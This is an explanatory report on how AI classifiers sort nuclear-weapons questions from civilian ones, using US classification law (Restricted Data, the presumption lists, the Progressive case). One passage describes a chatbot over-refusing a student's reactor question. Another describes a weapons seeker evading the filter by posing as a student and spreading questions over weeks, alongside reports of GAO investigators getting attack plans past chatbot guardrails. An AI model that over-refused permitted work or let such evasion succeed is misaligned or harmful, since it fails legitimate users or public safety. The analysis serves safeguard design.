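# Separating weapons-relevant from civilian nuclear content in AI safeguards

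## Why nuclear questions are hard for an AI filter to sort

Companies that offer AI chatbots, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, try to keep them from helping anyone build a nuclear weapon, but also want them to explain power stations, help hospital physicists and check physics homework. To tell weapons requests from legitimate ones, they usually rely on an automated filter that reads the conversation. Nuclear questions are hard to sort this way because civilian and military nuclear technology rest on the same science, so a reactor engineer and a would-be bomb maker use much of the same vocabulary. The US government also decides which nuclear knowledge is secret and keeps much of its detailed guidance secret too, so a company cannot simply look up what counts as secret.

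### The shared physics

Power reactors and nuclear weapons start from the same basic equations, which any university course in reactor physics teaches. Both rely on fission, the splitting of a heavy atom's nucleus in two. When a nucleus of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, absorbs a neutron, it usually splits, releasing a great deal of energy and two or three new neutrons. If those neutrons split further nuclei, the result is a chain reaction. Engineers track the reaction with k, the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another. The reaction dies away if k is below 1, holds steady at exactly 1, and grows above 1. Operators of a power reactor hold k at 1 for months and use the heat to make steam, while a weapon needs k well above 1 for a tiny fraction of a second.

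Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3–5%, while weapons programs have generally enriched it to about 90%. Both use the same basic technology, which is why diplomats have argued for decades over enrichment plants that their owners describe as civilian.

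Inside a uranium-fueled reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which can sustain a chain reaction. Reprocessing chemically separates that plutonium and the leftover uranium from the used fuel. Several countries have used reprocessing to make bombs, and France uses it on an industrial scale to make fresh reactor fuel.

Producing medical isotopes can involve enriched uranium, neutron irradiation and chemical separation. Technetium-99m, the isotope hospitals use most for diagnostic scans, comes from the decay of molybdenum-99. Producers make most of their molybdenum-99 by placing uranium targets in a research reactor, where neutrons split some of the uranium, and then chemically separating out the molybdenum. For decades, the largest producers used highly enriched uranium for the targets. A hospital pharmacist who asks a chatbot why the supply has run short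 may therefore mention all three topics in one message, even if they only want to know about next month's heart scans.

A weapons question differs from a civilian one partly in its purpose and partly in asking for details that only a weapon requires. The text of a question may not reveal its purpose, and anyone can claim to be a student. The details do appear in the text, but recognizing them requires knowing which ones matter, and governments guard that knowledge.

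### What a safeguard can do with a request

Suppose a user asks how reprocessing plants handle used fuel. The company can let the chatbot answer, in full or in general terms, or have it refuse. It can also fall back, which means sending the request to a less capable model that can explain the general idea but is less useful for hard technical work. Or it can let the answer through and flag the conversation for review by a second program or by staff. Companies can combine these responses, and their choice changes the consequences of a mistake. A user who is wrongly flagged still gets an answer but loses some privacy, while one who is wrongly refused gets no answer.

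These choices often rely on a classifier, an automated system that labels a conversation, here as concerning or benign. Anthropic compares its nuclear classifier to an email spam filter. Such classifiers typically give each conversation a score, and the company picks the score above which the system raises a flag. Lowering this cutoff catches more people who are after a weapon but also flags more students. A company could avoid this trade-off only if the scores of concerning and benign conversations did not overlap, but the shared vocabulary makes those scores more similar.

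Three measures describe how well a classifier does. The detection rate is the share of truly concerning conversations that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of truly benign conversations that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are truly concerning. Precision is the one that surprises people, because it depends on how rare the concerning conversations are. Write D for the detection rate, F for the false positive rate and p for the share of all conversations that are truly concerning. Then:

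precision = (D × p) / (D × p + F × (1 − p))

In a hypothetical set of one million conversations, 100 are truly concerning. A classifier with a 95% detection rate catches 95 of them and misses 5. Its precision then depends on its false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Concerning conversations flagged | Benign conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
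| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | about 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | about 49% |

With a false positive rate of 1%, about 99 of every 100 flags here fall on innocent people. Even at a rate of one in ten thousand, half of the flags are wrong. A company that refused every flagged request would therefore mostly be refusing people with ordinary questions, whereas a company that only sent flagged requests to a second review could tolerate many more flags.

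A fourth figure, accuracy, is the share of all labels that are correct. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) and other news reports quoted an accuracy of 96% for Anthropic's classifier. With the invented numbers above, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate but would miss every concerning conversation. Interpreting an accuracy figure therefore requires knowing the mix of concerning and benign conversations in the test, and whether the errors were missed concerning conversations or false alarms.

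### Refusing the student, helping the weapons seeker

A student revising for an exam asks a chatbot why operators make a reactor supercritical when they want more power. "Supercritical" means that k, the neutron multiplication factor, is above 1, and operators take a reactor very slightly past that point every time they raise its output. But the word suggests a bomb to an outsider. If the filter reacts to it and the chatbot declines, the result is an over-refusal, which means declining or degrading an answer to a legitimate request. The student can find a textbook, but the same filter also screens requests from plant safety engineers, radiologists, journalists and arms-control analysts, and the analysts can hardly do their jobs without writing about weapons.

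Suppose someone who does want a weapon also claims to be a student, never types the word "bomb", and spreads the questions over several weeks so that each one looks like coursework. The filter passes them all and the chatbot helps. A student who is wrongly refused can complain, but nobody complains about a miss, so the company may never learn of it. Chatbot safeguards do let harmful requests through. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, developed detailed attack plans with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite the guardrails on all four. That finding concerns attack planning, though, and gives no failure rate for nuclear questions.

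A filter that labels benign conversations as harmful is a nuisance to scientists, while one that labels harmful conversations as benign leaves a gap in security. People easily confuse these errors. In *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, Axios first reported that Anthropic's classifier had mislabeled benign test conversations as harmful. Axios later corrected the article to say that the classifier had labeled 5.2% of the harmful conversations as benign.

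The categories are just as easy to confuse. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) reported that the classifier could block "concerning" conversations, "like those about building nuclear reactors." Anthropic's announcement had classed nuclear energy as benign, together with medicine and policy. Semafor's description was probably a slip in a short news item, but an understandable one. A state that wants plutonium needs a reactor to make it in, so some questions about building reactors would concern a weapons inspector, though far more would not. The word "reactor" appears in both kinds, so telling them apart depends on the type of reactor, the level of detail and what else the user has asked. Judging those takes someone who knows both power reactors and weapons programs well.

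### Why the Energy Department tests AI models

In the United States, most of the people with that knowledge work for or with the Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear warheads. The department's *Nuclear Security* page lists the atomic weapons enterprise, the peaceful use of nuclear technology and nonproliferation (stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and materials) as parts of a single mission. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration, or NNSA, manages the weapons stockpile and nonproliferation work. Much of the research takes place at the department's national laboratories. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design warheads, while Idaho National Laboratory specializes in civilian reactors. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on reactor testing also places the design, construction and operation of advanced research reactors under the department's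 jurisdiction.

An AI company has little nuclear weapons expertise and is usually not authorized to see the classified information. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, held workshops with nuclear security experts. According to its *Research Update* (2026), the experts warned that it is difficult to make progress on nuclear risk without extensive expertise and access to highly classified information. The Forum therefore studied the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities instead of weapons development. Even within this narrower scope, it concluded that companies often lack the detail they need to design good tests or to say what level of capability counts as a risk. Anthropic says it turned to NNSA because information about nuclear weapons is too sensitive for a private company to evaluate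 the risk alone.

The government's involvement began with presidential instructions that have since been rescinded. In an executive order of October 30, 2023, the White House gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days to plan tools for evaluating whether AI models could produce outputs that pose nuclear, nonproliferation and other threats, and called for guardrails to reduce the risk. In April 2024 NNSA began red teaming one of Anthropic's models, Claude 3 Sonnet, which meant having experts try to make it reveal dangerous information. *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (Axios, 2024) reported that Anthropic believes this was the first use of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, in a top secret environment. On October 24, 2024, President Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial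 Intelligence* (2024), which left most voluntary safety testing to the Commerce Department but gave the Energy Department the lead on nuclear risk. The Energy Department, acting mainly through NNSA, was to develop classified and unclassified tests, including some that use Restricted Data, the legal category of secret nuclear information. It had to complete a first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of NNSA receiving it, and report to the president at least once a year. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). On June 5, 2026, he rescinded the 2024 memorandum and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

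The public text of the replacement contains no instruction to test AI models for nuclear risk. It provides for a classified annex within 90 days and for partnerships with willing companies that may include joint red teaming, though the partnerships' stated aim is to secure American AI technology against theft and attack. The Department of Energy's *AI* page still describes NNSA as leading the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, but the page is undated and appears to predate the change. The testing may have continued after the repeal, since NNSA was testing Claude six months before the 2024 memorandum existed and Anthropic has described the cooperation as voluntary throughout. The repeal removed the public requirement to test, along with its deadlines and annual report to the president.

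## How the Energy Department decides which nuclear information is secret

Nuclear information is secret by default, whereas most other government secrets are secret because an official decided they should be. Congress wrote a definition broad enough to cover nearly everything about weapons, nuclear materials and reactors, and left officials to release whatever they judged safe. The Energy Department now makes these decisions using a published regulation, classification guides that the public cannot read, and trained reviewers who apply the guides to documents.

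### A definition that covers almost everything

In December 1945, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill to separate nuclear information in roughly the way AI companies are trying to now. It left "basic scientific information" free and restricted only "related technical information." According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, the line between them proved too difficult to draw. The Atomic Energy Act that became law on August 1, 1946 controlled both kinds. News of Soviet atomic spying in the United States and Canada had reinforced the case for secrecy.

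The 1946 Act created Restricted Data, a category that covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to produce power. The new civilian Atomic Energy Commission could publish only data that it judged would not adversely affect the common defense and security. Quist calls this a severe test. Almost any useful fact about reactors might help a rival slightly, so an official who took the wording seriously could release very little.

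That became a problem once American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations. In December 1953 President Eisenhower also offered, in a speech to the United Nations, to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries. Congress replaced the Act the following year, and the 1954 version, since amended, is still in force. It defines Restricted Data as all data concerning:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
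- the production of special nuclear material, which means plutonium and certain forms of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction;
- the use of special nuclear material to produce energy.

The definition excludes data that officials have declassified or moved to another category. The subjects it covers had hardly changed, apart from the explicit mention of weapon design. The more important change was to the test for release, which became whether publication would pose "undue risk." This wording lets an official accept a small risk for a large benefit. Congress also added industrial progress and public understanding to the reasons for spreading nuclear knowledge, and ordered a continuous review of what could be released. Quist credits those additions with the later release of much atomic-energy information.

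Congress kept the rule that information fitting the definition is Restricted Data from the moment someone produces it, even if no official has ever looked at it. Specialists call such information "born classified." This makes nuclear secrecy unusual, because ordinary national security information, such as a diplomatic cable, becomes classified only when an authorized official decides that it meets the conditions in a presidential order. Restricted Data also need not belong to the government, so in principle an idea that a private citizen works out alone can qualify.

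Read literally, the Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data covers even a student's question about why operators make a reactor supercritical, because the answer is data on the use of special nuclear material to produce energy. Textbooks can print the answer because officials declassified that kind of reactor physics decades ago. Nearly every legitimate nuclear question falls within the Act's subjects, so the Act alone gives a filter designer little help. Which information is still secret depends on the exceptions officials have been adding since the 1940s.

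Formerly Restricted Data, one of the categories created in 1954, is still classified despite its name. It consists mainly of information on the military use of weapons, which the Energy and Defense Departments have jointly moved out of the Restricted Data category so that military personnel can see it with their ordinary clearances. Officials can also move information on other countries' nuclear programs into Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information, a category meant for intelligence work.

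### Deciding about a new fact

Officials made these decisions for half a century without a codified regulation. The Energy Department, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's authority over nuclear secrets in 1977, first codified its procedure at the end of 1997, in Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and rewrote the rules in 2018. The current version, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*, applies to every federal agency with access to Restricted Data, because the Act gives the department authority over such information across the government.

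The Director of the department's Office of Classification decides whether a new piece of nuclear information is Restricted Data. This decision is called the initial determination, and no other agency can make it. Until the Director decides, everyone must treat new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data as classified.

To classify information, the Director must find that it concerns one of the Act's three subjects and that its unauthorized release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk to the common defense and security. The Director must also check that no prohibition applies. Under section 1045.75, officials may not use classification to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. They also may not choose an improper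 classification level to limit access, or withhold information that bears solely on the physical environment or on public or worker health and safety. That last prohibition would not cover a record of radiation doses at a plant if the record also revealed how much plutonium the plant had produced.

The Director then consults the presumption lists, two published lists of subjects that the department generally presumes to be classified or unclassified. Finally, the Director weighs seven criteria in section 1045.70:

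1. whether the information is so widely known, or so obvious to knowledgeable observers, that classifying it would make the classification system less credible;
2. whether publishing it would help someone develop countermeasures to US weapons or otherwise put those weapons in jeopardy;
3. whether it would hinder nonproliferation by significantly helping potential adversaries to build or improve nuclear weapons, produce material for them, or make other military use of nuclear energy;
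4. whether it would help terrorists to build a nuclear weapon, make nuclear materials or carry out an attack with special nuclear material;
5. whether publishing it would damage US foreign relations;
6. whether publishing it would benefit the public, taking into account its value for debate, education and economic growth;
7. whether publishing it would benefit a government program by lowering its costs or making it more acceptable to the public.

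The regulation doesn't assign weights to these criteria, so two careful officials could disagree about whether to classify the same fact. The wording suggests that some criteria are stricter than others, since help to a potential adversary must be significant to count, while the criterion on terrorists has no such threshold. The criteria also include the benefits of publication, which a filter built only to detect danger would leave out.

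Under the criterion on widely known information, the department may leave a fact unclassified even if it is useful to a weapons program, because classifying what every specialist already knows would achieve little and make the department look foolish. An AI company that allowed its chatbot to explain everything unclassified would therefore be adopting a standard that the department designed for a different purpose.

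New information that fits the definition is secret while the Director decides whether to classify it, but the Director cannot classify it if significant doubt remains about the need to do so.

Quist thought this rule fitted badly with the Act. If nuclear information is born classified, officials recognize that it falls within the definition, rather than classifying it, and then decide whether to release it. The Act's test for release is the absence of undue risk, and Quist doubted that it allows officials to release information merely because the need for secrecy is uncertain. The 1990s version that Quist criticized also required officials to declassify existing secrets in cases of significant doubt. The current version bars the Director from classifying new information in such cases but does not explicitly require officials to declassify existing secrets.

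When the Director classifies something, its level depends on the damage that disclosure could cause. Information is Top Secret if disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause exceptionally grave damage to national security, and Secret if it could reasonably be expected to cause serious damage. It is Confidential if disclosure would pose an undue risk to the common defense and security. Information must meet that same condition to be classified at all, so all Restricted Data is at least Confidential.

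### Guides and the people who apply them

The Director rules on individual facts, but laboratories and agencies produce reports, drawings, emails and slides that may each contain hundreds of them. Classification guides help people apply the rulings to these materials. A guide is a detailed written record, usually about one system, program or project, that lists which facts are classified, at what level and in which category. An invented entry might read "operating temperature of component X: Confidential, Restricted Data." The Director's new rulings are added to the guides where appropriate so that nobody has to ask the same question again.

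Derivative classifiers, who may be government employees or contractors, check the facts in a document against existing guidance and mark it accordingly. They must train before they start and again every two years. They may classify only in subjects where they have expertise, so a nuclear engineer who specializes in reactor cores would not mark a document on warhead electronics. Classifiers can rely on a guide, a shorter notice called a classification bulletin, or an earlier document in which each passage is marked separately. They can also classify a combination of facts that are each unclassified on their own. Classifiers who knowingly or negligently misclassify a document can face anything from a reprimand to criminal penalties.

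Classifiers need less authority to raise a document's classification than to lower it. They can copy a higher marking from an earlier document, but they need a guide or bulletin to lower the level and specially delegated authority to declassify the document. They cannot clear a document for publication if it might contain Restricted Data. The Director or an Energy Department official with delegated authority has to review it first.

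If no guide covers a fact, the classifier asks the official who manages Restricted Data in their agency, who may know of other guidance. If that official finds none, the document goes to the Director, who has 30 days to establish whether existing guidance already makes the information classified. If it does not, the Director makes an initial determination and must report the result within 90 days of receiving the document. Meanwhile, everyone must protect the document as at least Secret.

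Many of the guides are classified. Agencies must also safeguard the unclassified ones and limit them to people with a need to know. An AI company without official access can learn how the department reasons in general, but its decisions about specific facts are in the guides.

Restricted Data never becomes public automatically, however old it is. Ordinary national security information can carry a date or event that ends its secrecy, but an authorized person must act to release nuclear information. The department reviews its guides at least once every five years to see whether their contents still meet the criteria. A more senior official, the Director of the Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security, decides whether to declassify information, and needs the Defense Department's agreement to declassify Formerly Restricted Data.

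People with access to Restricted Data are expected to challenge classifications they think are wrong. Their agency must give an initial response within 60 days, and they can appeal if they are dissatisfied with the response or have not received one after 180 days. Members of the public can propose that the department declassify something, or request a mandatory declassification review (MDR) of a document they can describe well enough for the department to find. The department does not accept review requests for documents that contain only Restricted Data on weapon engineering, blueprints and design. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *DOE-Specific Procedures for MDR Requests*, the department also decides the final appeal over Restricted Data. The interagency panel that hears appeals about other government secrets cannot review these decisions.

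### What the two published lists cover

The presumption lists are the closest public guide to which nuclear information is classified. They appear in section 1045.80 of the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*. The abbreviations stand for Restricted Data and two related categories, Formerly Restricted Data and Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information. The lists have 14 entries for subjects presumed unclassified and 6 for subjects presumed to be Restricted Data, the same numbers as in the 1990s version. The table groups all 20 by subject.

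| Subject | Presumed unclassified | Presumed Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Basic science | Mathematics, physics, chemistry, engineering, materials science, biology and medicine | No entry |
| Fusion | Magnetic confinement fusion technology | No entry |
| Reactors | Civilian power reactors and their fuel cycle, except enrichment technology | Features of military reactors, especially naval ones, that civilian power reactors neither share nor require |
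| Producing nuclear material | General descriptions and theory of production processes; reprocessing technology and reactor products, unless they reveal classified production rates or inventories | Details of the critical steps or components |
| Properties of materials | Uranium, thorium and their ores; properties of uranium, plutonium and most of their alloys and compounds at standard temperature and pressure | Properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, where they are mainly useful only for weapon design and analysis |
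| Weapons | The fact that weapons have certain safety features; generic effects of nuclear explosions | Detailed designs and functional descriptions, including those of retired weapons; vulnerabilities of US weapons; deployments, yields and other military performance |
| US nuclear tests | That a test took place, when, where and within what range of yields | No entry |
| Energy Department sites and stocks | Total inventories and production rates of special nuclear material that do not give away the weapons stockpile; types of waste; the presence of a material at a named site | No entry |
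| Health and environment | Information solely about public or worker health and safety or environmental quality | No entry |

Academic physics and nuclear medicine fall under basic science, so a lecture on fission or a radiologist's question about a diagnostic scan is presumed unclassified. Questions about making medical isotopes also involve reactor products and reprocessing technology, which the list generally treats as unclassified. However, the entry on civilian fuel excludes enrichment technology, so it would not cover a question about how a supplier enriched its uranium.

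Most reactor physics is easy to place because the list of information presumed unclassified covers civilian power reactors and their fuel cycle. It does not name university research reactors, although much of the work done with them would count as basic science. The lists leave a wider gap in fusion. Magnetic confinement, which uses magnetic fields to hold a very hot gas in place, is presumed unclassified. Inertial confinement, which uses lasers or other means to compress a small fuel pellet, is on neither list, and some research in that field serves weapons programs. A person deciding whether a new inertial confinement result is classified would have to consult the guides without a published presumption to start from.

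For naval reactors, the department compares military technology with its civilian counterpart. The US Navy's reactors, like those in many power stations, use pressurized water to carry heat away from the fuel. An explanation of how that works is not secret, because it applies equally to a power station, but a feature that only a submarine needs is presumed to be secret. A filter that flagged every mention of submarine reactors would therefore catch much ordinary engineering. Distinguishing submarine-only features from shared ones would require detailed knowledge of both kinds of reactor.

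Detailed weapon designs are presumed to be Restricted Data even after the weapon has left service. But a historian can write about when and where the United States tested its bombs, and a civil defense planner can discuss the general effects of an explosion. The approximate yield of a test is on the open list, while the yield of a particular weapon is on the secret list. Information about plutonium at ordinary temperatures and pressures is also on the open list, but its behavior in a nuclear explosion can be secret. Searching for words such as "yield" and "plutonium" would not separate these cases, because they differ in how detailed the information is, what conditions it describes, and what else it is useful for.

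The lists cannot settle every case, even for someone who can make those distinctions. Under section 1045.80, "generally" means as a rule, but not necessarily in every case. The lists cover only some nuclear subjects, and a new fact does not become classified or unclassified just because its subject is listed. Someone who wants to depart from the presumption has to start with it and explain why this fact is different. The seven criteria then determine whether the fact is classified.

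Suppose a chemist discovered a way to greatly simplify the production of weapons material. Chemistry is on the unclassified list, so the presumption would favor publication, but the criteria on nonproliferation and terrorism could outweigh it. The Director may classify new information in a subject that the department has already declassified, unless the information has spread widely in the open literature. This power already appeared in the 1990s rules. Quist noted that it departed from an earlier view of the Act, under which the department could not reclassify Restricted Data after releasing it.

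People outside the Department of Energy cannot easily tell how often officials depart from the presumptions. When the department rewrote Part 1045, it removed a requirement to justify exceptions separately and ended an annual report. Its *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) explained that the presumptions are only a starting point and that the Director would justify any exception while weighing the criteria anyway. The department had received only one request for the annual report since 1997. That was a reasonable argument for saving paperwork, but the report might have been more useful now than it was then, because AI companies could have used it to judge how often a presumption holds.

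### How an article on reactor fuel would go through the procedure

Suppose an engineer at a national laboratory has measured how uranium fuel pellets swell and crack over several years in a power reactor, and wants to publish the results. Power companies would want to see them, because the fuel's condition affects how long it can safely stay in the reactor.

Read literally, the Act covers the article because it concerns the use of fuel containing enriched uranium, a special nuclear material, to produce energy. The engineer can reasonably expect the information to be declassified already, since civilian power reactors and their fuel cycle are on the unclassified list. But the engineer also works on classified projects, and the laboratory decides that the draft might contain Restricted Data. Because the article is meant for publication, the laboratory sends it to an Energy Department official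 authorized to clear documents for release.

That official looks for a guide that covers the behavior of civilian reactor fuel. If the guide lists the relevant facts as unclassified, and the article contains nothing else of concern, the official clears the article and the engineer submits it to the journal. Nearly all such articles are probably cleared this way.

If the measurement is so new that no guide covers it, the article goes to the Director. Until there is a ruling, the laboratory must protect the article as at least Secret, even though it is about power-station fuel. The Director has up to 30 days to check whether existing guidance settles the question. If it does not, the Director begins an initial determination.

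The article clearly falls within one of the Act's subjects, so the Director has to consider whether its release would cause undue risk. The Director then considers the prohibitions, which would matter if, for example, a manager wanted to keep the results secret because they revealed an embarrassing mistake or would help a competing fuel supplier. The protection for health and safety information probably would not be enough to decide whether the article can be released, because the article covers the fuel's performance as well as its safety.

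The entry for civilian power reactors on the presumption lists supports publication. The entry for uranium compounds gives less support because it covers their properties at standard temperature and pressure, and fuel in an operating reactor is far hotter. The Director can still rely on the broader entry for civilian reactors.

Most of the criteria then favor leaving the article unclassified. Engineers have published similar measurements for decades, so classifying these would look odd. The results reveal nothing about US weapons and would give little help to a government or terrorist group that wanted one. Publication could make power stations safer and cheaper to run, and save the department from paying for the same experiment twice. If the Director still had significant doubt about whether secrecy was necessary, the rule would require the article to be unclassified. The ruling would then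 go into a guide if appropriate.

A single added paragraph could change the outcome. If the engineer compared the pellets with submarine fuel, the reviewer would have to check whether that paragraph described a feature found only in military reactors. The department could put any secret material in a classified addendum and publish the rest, as Part 1045 recommends when it is important to give the public as much information as possible.

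A chatbot's filter may have a second or less to judge a question about the same pellets, and it has no guide. The published lists would probably be enough for this question. For the submarine comparison, the filter could use the lists to identify what to look for, but not to determine whether the comparison contained it.

Information ruled unclassified is not always free to publish. Quist describes two amendments to the Act, from 1980 and 1981, that permit controls on certain unclassified information. The 1980 amendment covers details such as how a licensed nuclear facility protects its material against theft or sabotage. Someone asking about the guards and alarms around a fuel store could therefore be requesting controlled information, even if the answer would contain no weapons secrets.

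### The expiry date that never took effect

In 2026 the department tried to put an expiry date on Part 1045. An executive order of April 9, 2025 had required the department and three other agencies to add "sunset" dates to regulations issued under certain energy laws, including the Atomic Energy Act. Each regulation would lapse on its date unless the agency extended it, which was meant to make agencies reconsider old rules.

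The Department of Energy (2026) published its sunset rule on May 29, covering 28 parts of its regulations. Most would have lapsed after a year. Part 1045 and six others would have lasted five years, because the Secretary of Energy judged that they affected the department's ability to protect its personnel, facilities, materials and information. A new section, 1045.226, would have ended Part 1045 on July 13, 2031 unless the department extended it.

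The department had issued this as a direct final rule, a shortcut for changes that an agency expects to be uncontroversial, and had promised to withdraw it if significant objections arrived by June 29. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) objected that the department had not shown good cause for using the shortcut on a measure that "effectively repeals hundreds of regulations." The department withdrew the rule on July 9, four days before it was due to take effect, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). In the online Code of Federal Regulations for August 10, Part 1045 still ends at section 1045.225 and has no expiry date.

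On the day it issued the direct final rule, the Department of Energy also published an identical proposal, *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), to fall back on if the rule drew objections. The department may still adopt the proposal, which was pending in July with no date set for a decision.

If Part 1045 lapsed, nuclear information would still be born classified under the Act. But the published criteria, the presumption lists, the rule on significant doubt and the procedures for challenging a classification would lose their force unless the department replaced them. The department and its predecessors kept nuclear secrets for decades before codifying any of these rules, and the department could presumably work without codified rules again. The lapse would mainly hurt outsiders, including AI companies, who rely on the regulation to see roughly what is classified and to argue that a particular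 fact should not be.

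## Whether an AI answer built from public sources can be secret

A chatbot trained only on public books and web pages might still write something that counts as a nuclear secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act's "born secret" doctrine, nuclear information is classified from the moment it is created, with no exception for people who work from public sources.

Nobody has settled how far the doctrine reaches beyond the government. During the Second World War, officials assumed that nuclear secrecy covered only what government employees produced. The 1946 Act restricted "all data" on certain subjects but, according to *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012), was vague about whether that included data produced outside the government. Many people at the time thought it did. In 1979 the government asked a judge to accept that reading in a dispute over a magazine article.

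### The hydrogen bomb article

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and wrote an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to print it to show that nuclear secrecy was oppressive and did not work. On February 27, 1979, the managing editor sent the department a copy and asked it to check the article's technical accuracy. Two officials concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data. The department's general counsel warned the editors by telephone that publication would injure the United States. An assistant secretary then met with them and offered to help rewrite the restricted passages so that the rest could be published. The magazine refused, and the government sued on March 8.

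In a brief quoted in *‘Born Classified’* (Goodale, 1979), the government argued that even Morland's original work could be Restricted Data. Congress had made such information "classified at birth" so that nobody could release it before officials could assess it. The government did not have to show that Morland had stolen anything or received a leak. It accepted that some facts in the article were public, but argued that the danger came from concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another."

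Goodale, a lawyer and New York Times Company executive, replied that every invention combines facts in the public domain. If the government was right, he argued, anyone's new idea about atomic weapons would immediately become government property. He also argued that the Act's ban on "communicating" Restricted Data did not cover publishing it. In 1971, a judge had drawn that distinction for similar wording in the Espionage Act when the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

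Three days after Goodale's column appeared, the trial judge temporarily barred the magazine from publishing the disputed passages. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) held that "communicates" includes publishing in a magazine. He found that some of the article was already public, but that it also contained concepts vital to the weapon that he could not find in public sources. He also gave weight to the expertise Morland had needed to separate relevant information from irrelevant, and to ask the right questions or guess correctly. This part of the ruling bears directly on AI because a language model can do much of that work for a user who lacks the expertise.

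The judge thought a medium-sized country might use the article to avoid dead ends and build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, writing that "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." He decided the case by comparing two possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but someone could later correct that error, whereas wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war. This argument is powerful, but it would justify censoring almost anything with a small chance of contributing to a catastrophe. Much therefore depends on how likely the harm is, and the expert witnesses disagreed sharply about that.

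In June the magazine again asked Warren to lift the injunction. Its lawyers showed that two government reports containing the same concepts had been on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos for several years, because officials had declassified them by mistake. Newspapers and magazines had also begun to discuss the concepts. Warren refused. He held that the mistaken release had not put the reports in the public domain, even though he could not tell whether foreign scientists had read them. He dismissed the press articles as speculation, writing that there was a marked difference between mentioning many concepts that might or might not matter and specifying the few that did.

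The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* recounts that the government gave up after other newspapers published the information, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November 1979. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit had dismissed the case on October 1, so no higher court ruled on whether the judge was right. His decision is a preliminary ruling by a single trial judge, and other courts need not follow it.

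### Two bomb designs from open sources

Three years before the Morland dispute, a Princeton undergraduate named John Aristotle Phillips set out to design an atomic bomb on paper from public sources for an arms control seminar. He wanted to show that governments needed to guard plutonium better. His adviser, the physicist Freeman Dyson, gave him an A. According to Lange's *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, Phillips and Dyson then took the story to the press, and Phillips turned down French and Pakistani requests for the paper.

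Accounts differ on what happened to the Phillips paper, which writers often cite as proof that a private person's work can become secret. Time reported that the federal government classified it, and that public sources became a "top-secret document" when Phillips assembled them. Lange does not mention classification. According to a summary of Fast Company's *How large language models can reconstruct forbidden knowledge*, Dyson removed the paper from circulation because he was alarmed at how easily Phillips had found the information. Goodale, writing while the episode was still recent, warned that under the government's theory it "could have enjoined" publication of the paper, which would be an odd warning if the government had already banned its distribution. The case is therefore weak evidence about what the government does with private work.

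The government's position is much clearer for a similar project of its own. In 1964 its Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked physicists with recent doctorates to design a credible nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. They succeeded in about three years. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that gets government records released, reports that any weapon design information they created was by law born classified. Officials could disclose that the physicists had succeeded using only unclassified sources, but further details were secret.

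When the department later released reports on the experiment, its reviewers removed even the list of public books and papers that the physicists had consulted. Anyone could have read these in a library, but a list of the useful ones would save a weapons designer much searching, and a chatbot could produce one in seconds. The physicists held clearances and worked for a government laboratory, so the experiment does not show that a private company's list would also be secret.

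### The argument for extending "born secret" to AI

Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that a chatbot's answer containing instructions for building a nuclear bomb may communicate Restricted Data under the Act, even if the model pieced it together from public sources. They think there is a high chance that a court would find a violation. They also say that the Secretary of Energy could subpoena the developer to examine what the model produces, and that the Attorney General could ask a court to stop anyone "about to" break the law.

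Zhang and Henderson go further for models whose weights are public. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's filters. They suggest that if people can extract secret nuclear information from published weights, the weights themselves may have been secret since the training run that put the information there. A company that keeps its weights private and filters the answers might need to worry only about secret outputs. A good filter could thus affect the model's legal status as well as the safety of its answers.

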